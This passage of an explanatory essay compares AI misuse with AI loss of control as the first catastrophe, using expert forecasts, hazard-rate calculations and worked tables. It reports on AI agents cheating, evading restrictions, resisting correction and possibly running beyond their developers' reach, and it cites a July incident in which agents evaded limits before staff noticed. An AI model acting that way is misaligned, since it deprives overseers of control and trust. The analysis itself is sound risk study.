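Misuse comes out slightly ahead, but the uncertainty is larger than the gap. The 95% interval is 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12% to 25% for power centralisation. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These risks overlap heavily, so their chances can't be combined as if they were independent, which would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The panel consisted of volunteers who rated only risks in their own specialities, where people tend to be most worried.

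The best recent forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed a panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

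Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI-caused errors in critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon. So the first disaster of this size could easily be an ordinary failure, such as an AI mistake that shuts down a power grid. If nobody intended the harm and staff could still switch the system off, it would be neither misuse nor loss of control. People arguing about which of the two dangers comes first tend to overlook this possibility.

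The panel also estimated the chance of a far worse event, in which AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a slow future, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
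|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 and five times as likely by 2050. It has much less effect on everyday misuse. The experts expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses for 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

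Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the panel's. If the experts' risk in the rapid future builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, it reaches about 2% by 2036. Hubinger gives a worse event more than a 10% chance over roughly the same period. But the panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July and before METR published its evidence that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, so some panel members might give higher figures today.

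Public opinion is harder to interpret. Franzen reports a September poll by Blue Rose Research, an American firm aligned with the Democrats, in which 64% of about 2,300 responses rated it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. That sounds gloomier than the public's 35% in the other survey, but "eventually" sets no deadline and "threaten" doesn't mean "destroy". The poll also came during a week of alarming headlines, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. Neither result shows whether people fear misuse or loss of control more.

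### Turning forecasts into yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines become easier to compare as **hazard rates**. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates for deaths, and engineers use them for broken machines. If the yearly rate is h, the chance of at least one event within T years is:

**chance = 1 − e^(−h × T)**

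A rate of 2% a year gives a 9.5% probability over five years, slightly less than five times 2%, because an event can happen for the first time only once. If the rate changes, h × T becomes the sum of the rates over the period.

The formula can also be used backwards, to get yearly rates from forecasts. The panel's experts thought that, if an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by their 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Combining medians this way is rough, but it implies a yearly rate of about 3% until 2031, 5% from 2031 to 2035, and 4% after that. The experts seem to expect AI to have a fairly steady chance of causing a disaster of this size each year.

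Their forecasts of a global catastrophe imply a different pattern. If progress is rapid, the yearly rate stays around 0.2% until 2050 and then falls to about 0.1% for the rest of the century. If progress is slow, the rate rises from about 0.02% to 0.05% and then drops back. People tend to give round numbers, so these small changes may mean little. But an eventual fall would make sense if they thought the danger would be greatest around the time very powerful AI arrives.

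### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction that helps explain these patterns. A **state risk** builds up for as long as some condition lasts. Humanity faces a small risk of an asteroid strike every year, so the risk over two centuries is about twice the risk over one. A **transition risk** comes from going through a change and ends when the change is complete. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

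Misuse is mostly a state risk. As long as dangerous models, willing attackers and weak defences exist together, each year brings another chance of an attack. The danger has no natural end, though better defences can lower the yearly chance and more capable open-weight models can raise it.

Loss of control is closer to a transition risk. The most dangerous period would come when AI systems become capable enough to resist correction and nobody yet knows whether they are aligned. If people get through that period with systems they can trust, much of the danger will have passed. Loss of control also has some features of a state risk, because companies already run thousands of imperfectly aligned agents every day, and the longer these agents run, the more chances they have to do something nobody foresaw.

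The distinction affects whether a slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose that building superhuman AI carries a 10% risk of permanent loss of control, and that catastrophic misuse has a 2% chance of happening each year until well-aligned superhuman AI ends that risk. Waiting a year adds almost two percentage points of misuse risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra safety work cuts the 10% to about 8% or less. But if superhuman AI would leave misuse as likely as before, waiting adds no misuse risk, and even a small gain in safety justifies it.

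### Working out which comes first

Take two catastrophes that would be equally bad, one caused by misuse and one by loss of control. Suppose, with invented rates, that misuse has a steady rate of 2% a year. Loss of control starts at 0.5% and doubles every year because AI systems become more capable. After t years, the rates are:

**misuse = 2%**

**loss of control = 0.5% × 2^t**

The two annual risks are equal after two years, when loss of control also reaches 2%. Misuse has been the higher risk until then, so its total risk so far is larger. After t years, the total risk is 2% × t for misuse and 0.5% × (2^t − 1) ÷ 0.693 for loss of control, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The totals become equal after about 3.4 years, at just under 7% each.

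A catastrophe can come first only if neither has happened yet. The chance that misuse comes first in any short period is therefore its rate multiplied by the chance that nothing has happened so far. Adding up these chances across periods gives the following results.

| After | Yearly rate of loss of control | Misuse came first | Loss of control came first | Neither has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
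| 1 year | 1% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 97.3% |
| 2 years | 2% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 94.0% |
| 3 years | 4% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 89.5% |
| 4 years | 8% | 7.5% | 9.7% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 16% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 72.4% |

Misuse is almost three times as likely as loss of control to cause the first catastrophe over the next year, but over five years loss of control is about twice as likely to come first. The answer therefore depends on whether someone is planning for next year or for 2031. At every point in the table, the most likely result is that neither has happened.

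Which danger comes first depends on how fast the rate of loss of control rises. The next table changes only the doubling time.

| Loss of control doubles every | Yearly rates cross after | Misuse first within 5 years | Loss of control first within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 7% | 91% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 9% | 19% |
| 18 months | 3 years | 9% | 9% |
| 2 years | 4 years | 9% | 6% |
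| Never | Never | 9% | 2% |

The figures in the misuse column barely change, but the chance that loss of control comes first ranges from 2% to 91%. When the doubling time is uncertain, using only the middle value can understate that chance. If six months, one year and two years are equally likely, the average chance is about 39%, twice the figure for one year, because the six-month case raises the average far more than the two-year case lowers it.

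If loss of control started at 0.05% a year instead of 0.5%, its yearly rate would overtake that of misuse after 5.3 years instead of two. A tenfold error in the starting rate therefore shifts the crossing by only a little over three doublings. That would still change the five-year answer, because the chance that loss of control comes first would fall to about 2%.

Nobody has measured how fast the risk of loss of control is growing. The time horizon of frontier models doubles every 3.6 months, but a model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as likely to escape control. Alignment could also improve, and some developers have already reduced their agents' cheating rates. But METR thinks the risk at Anthropic is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, so the risk could grow with each new model.

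A rate that doubles every year also can't keep doubling for long. Suppose better oversight stops the growth after two years, when both rates are 2%. Misuse then remains slightly more likely to have come first, however long one waits, because its rate was higher during those two years. Hubinger and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether anything will stop the growth in time.

The misuse rate might not stay flat either, since open-weight models keep getting better at hacking and possibly at biology. If it started at 2% a year and doubled every two years, while the loss-of-control rate doubled every year, the two rates would cross after four years instead of two. Misuse would still be more likely to cause the first catastrophe over five years.

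The calculation also treats the two dangers as independent until one strikes, but a near miss could change both rates. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A deadly terrorist attack might also convince a government that it needs stronger AI at once, which would raise the risk of loss of control.

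### Is what already happens the nearer catastrophe?

People often reason that misuse must be the nearer catastrophe because it already does harm every day. This reasoning works when small and large events come from the same process. Small earthquakes help geologists estimate how often large ones will strike, because earthquakes become less frequent in a regular way as their size increases.

Cyberattacks may follow a similar pattern, but the answer depends heavily on how quickly attacks become rarer as the damage grows. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year that each do about $1 million in damage. If attacks ten times as damaging are ten times as rare, an attack that does $1 billion in damage happens about once a year. If they are 30 times as rare, it happens about once in 27 years. The $1 million attacks are equally common in both cases. At least one cyberattack has already caused mass harm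 without today's AI. The White House put the cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread far beyond its original targets in Ukraine, at about $10 billion.

Biology has no such series of smaller incidents leading up to a catastrophe. Millions of romance scams are almost no evidence of how likely someone is to release a dangerous virus, because the two crimes need different people, skills and materials. So existing misuse doesn't show that a pandemic is near.

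If small events were enough to show that a catastrophe is near, METR's 44 incidents and the attack on Hugging Face would be evidence that loss of control is near too. Misuse has many more small events, but the danger depends on how often a small event turns into a large one, and nobody knows that for either misuse or loss of control.

### Must a danger without precedent be distant?

AI has never caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, but that doesn't show that loss of control is far off. The absence of a catastrophe is reassuring only if it has lasted a long time and conditions stay the same. In March 2025, frontier models could manage tasks of only about an hour, so people have had less than two years of experience with agents much more capable than that. Even if a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening each year, there would be a 25% chance of two years passing without one.

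If the risk is growing, the past is even less informative. In the worked example, loss of control starts at 0.5% a year and doubles annually, so its rate would have been 0.25% a year ago and 0.125% two years ago. The risk over all of history adds up to about 0.7%, so there would be a 99.3% chance of seeing no catastrophe so far, even though loss of control is on course to become the more likely first catastrophe within four years.

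Technology has sometimes moved quickly from speculation to reality. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later scientists in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. But a lack of precedent isn't evidence that a danger is close. Most predicted catastrophes never happen, and the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good thought likely in the twentieth century didn't arrive.

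We can learn more about the likelihood of an unprecedented danger by studying the steps that would lead to it than by noting that it has never happened. For loss of control, this means finding out whether agents evade restrictions, whether they could keep running somewhere their developers can't reach, and how long people take to notice. The evidence from the July attack is worrying on evasion and on how long people took to notice, but OpenAI's staff could still stop the agents once they knew.
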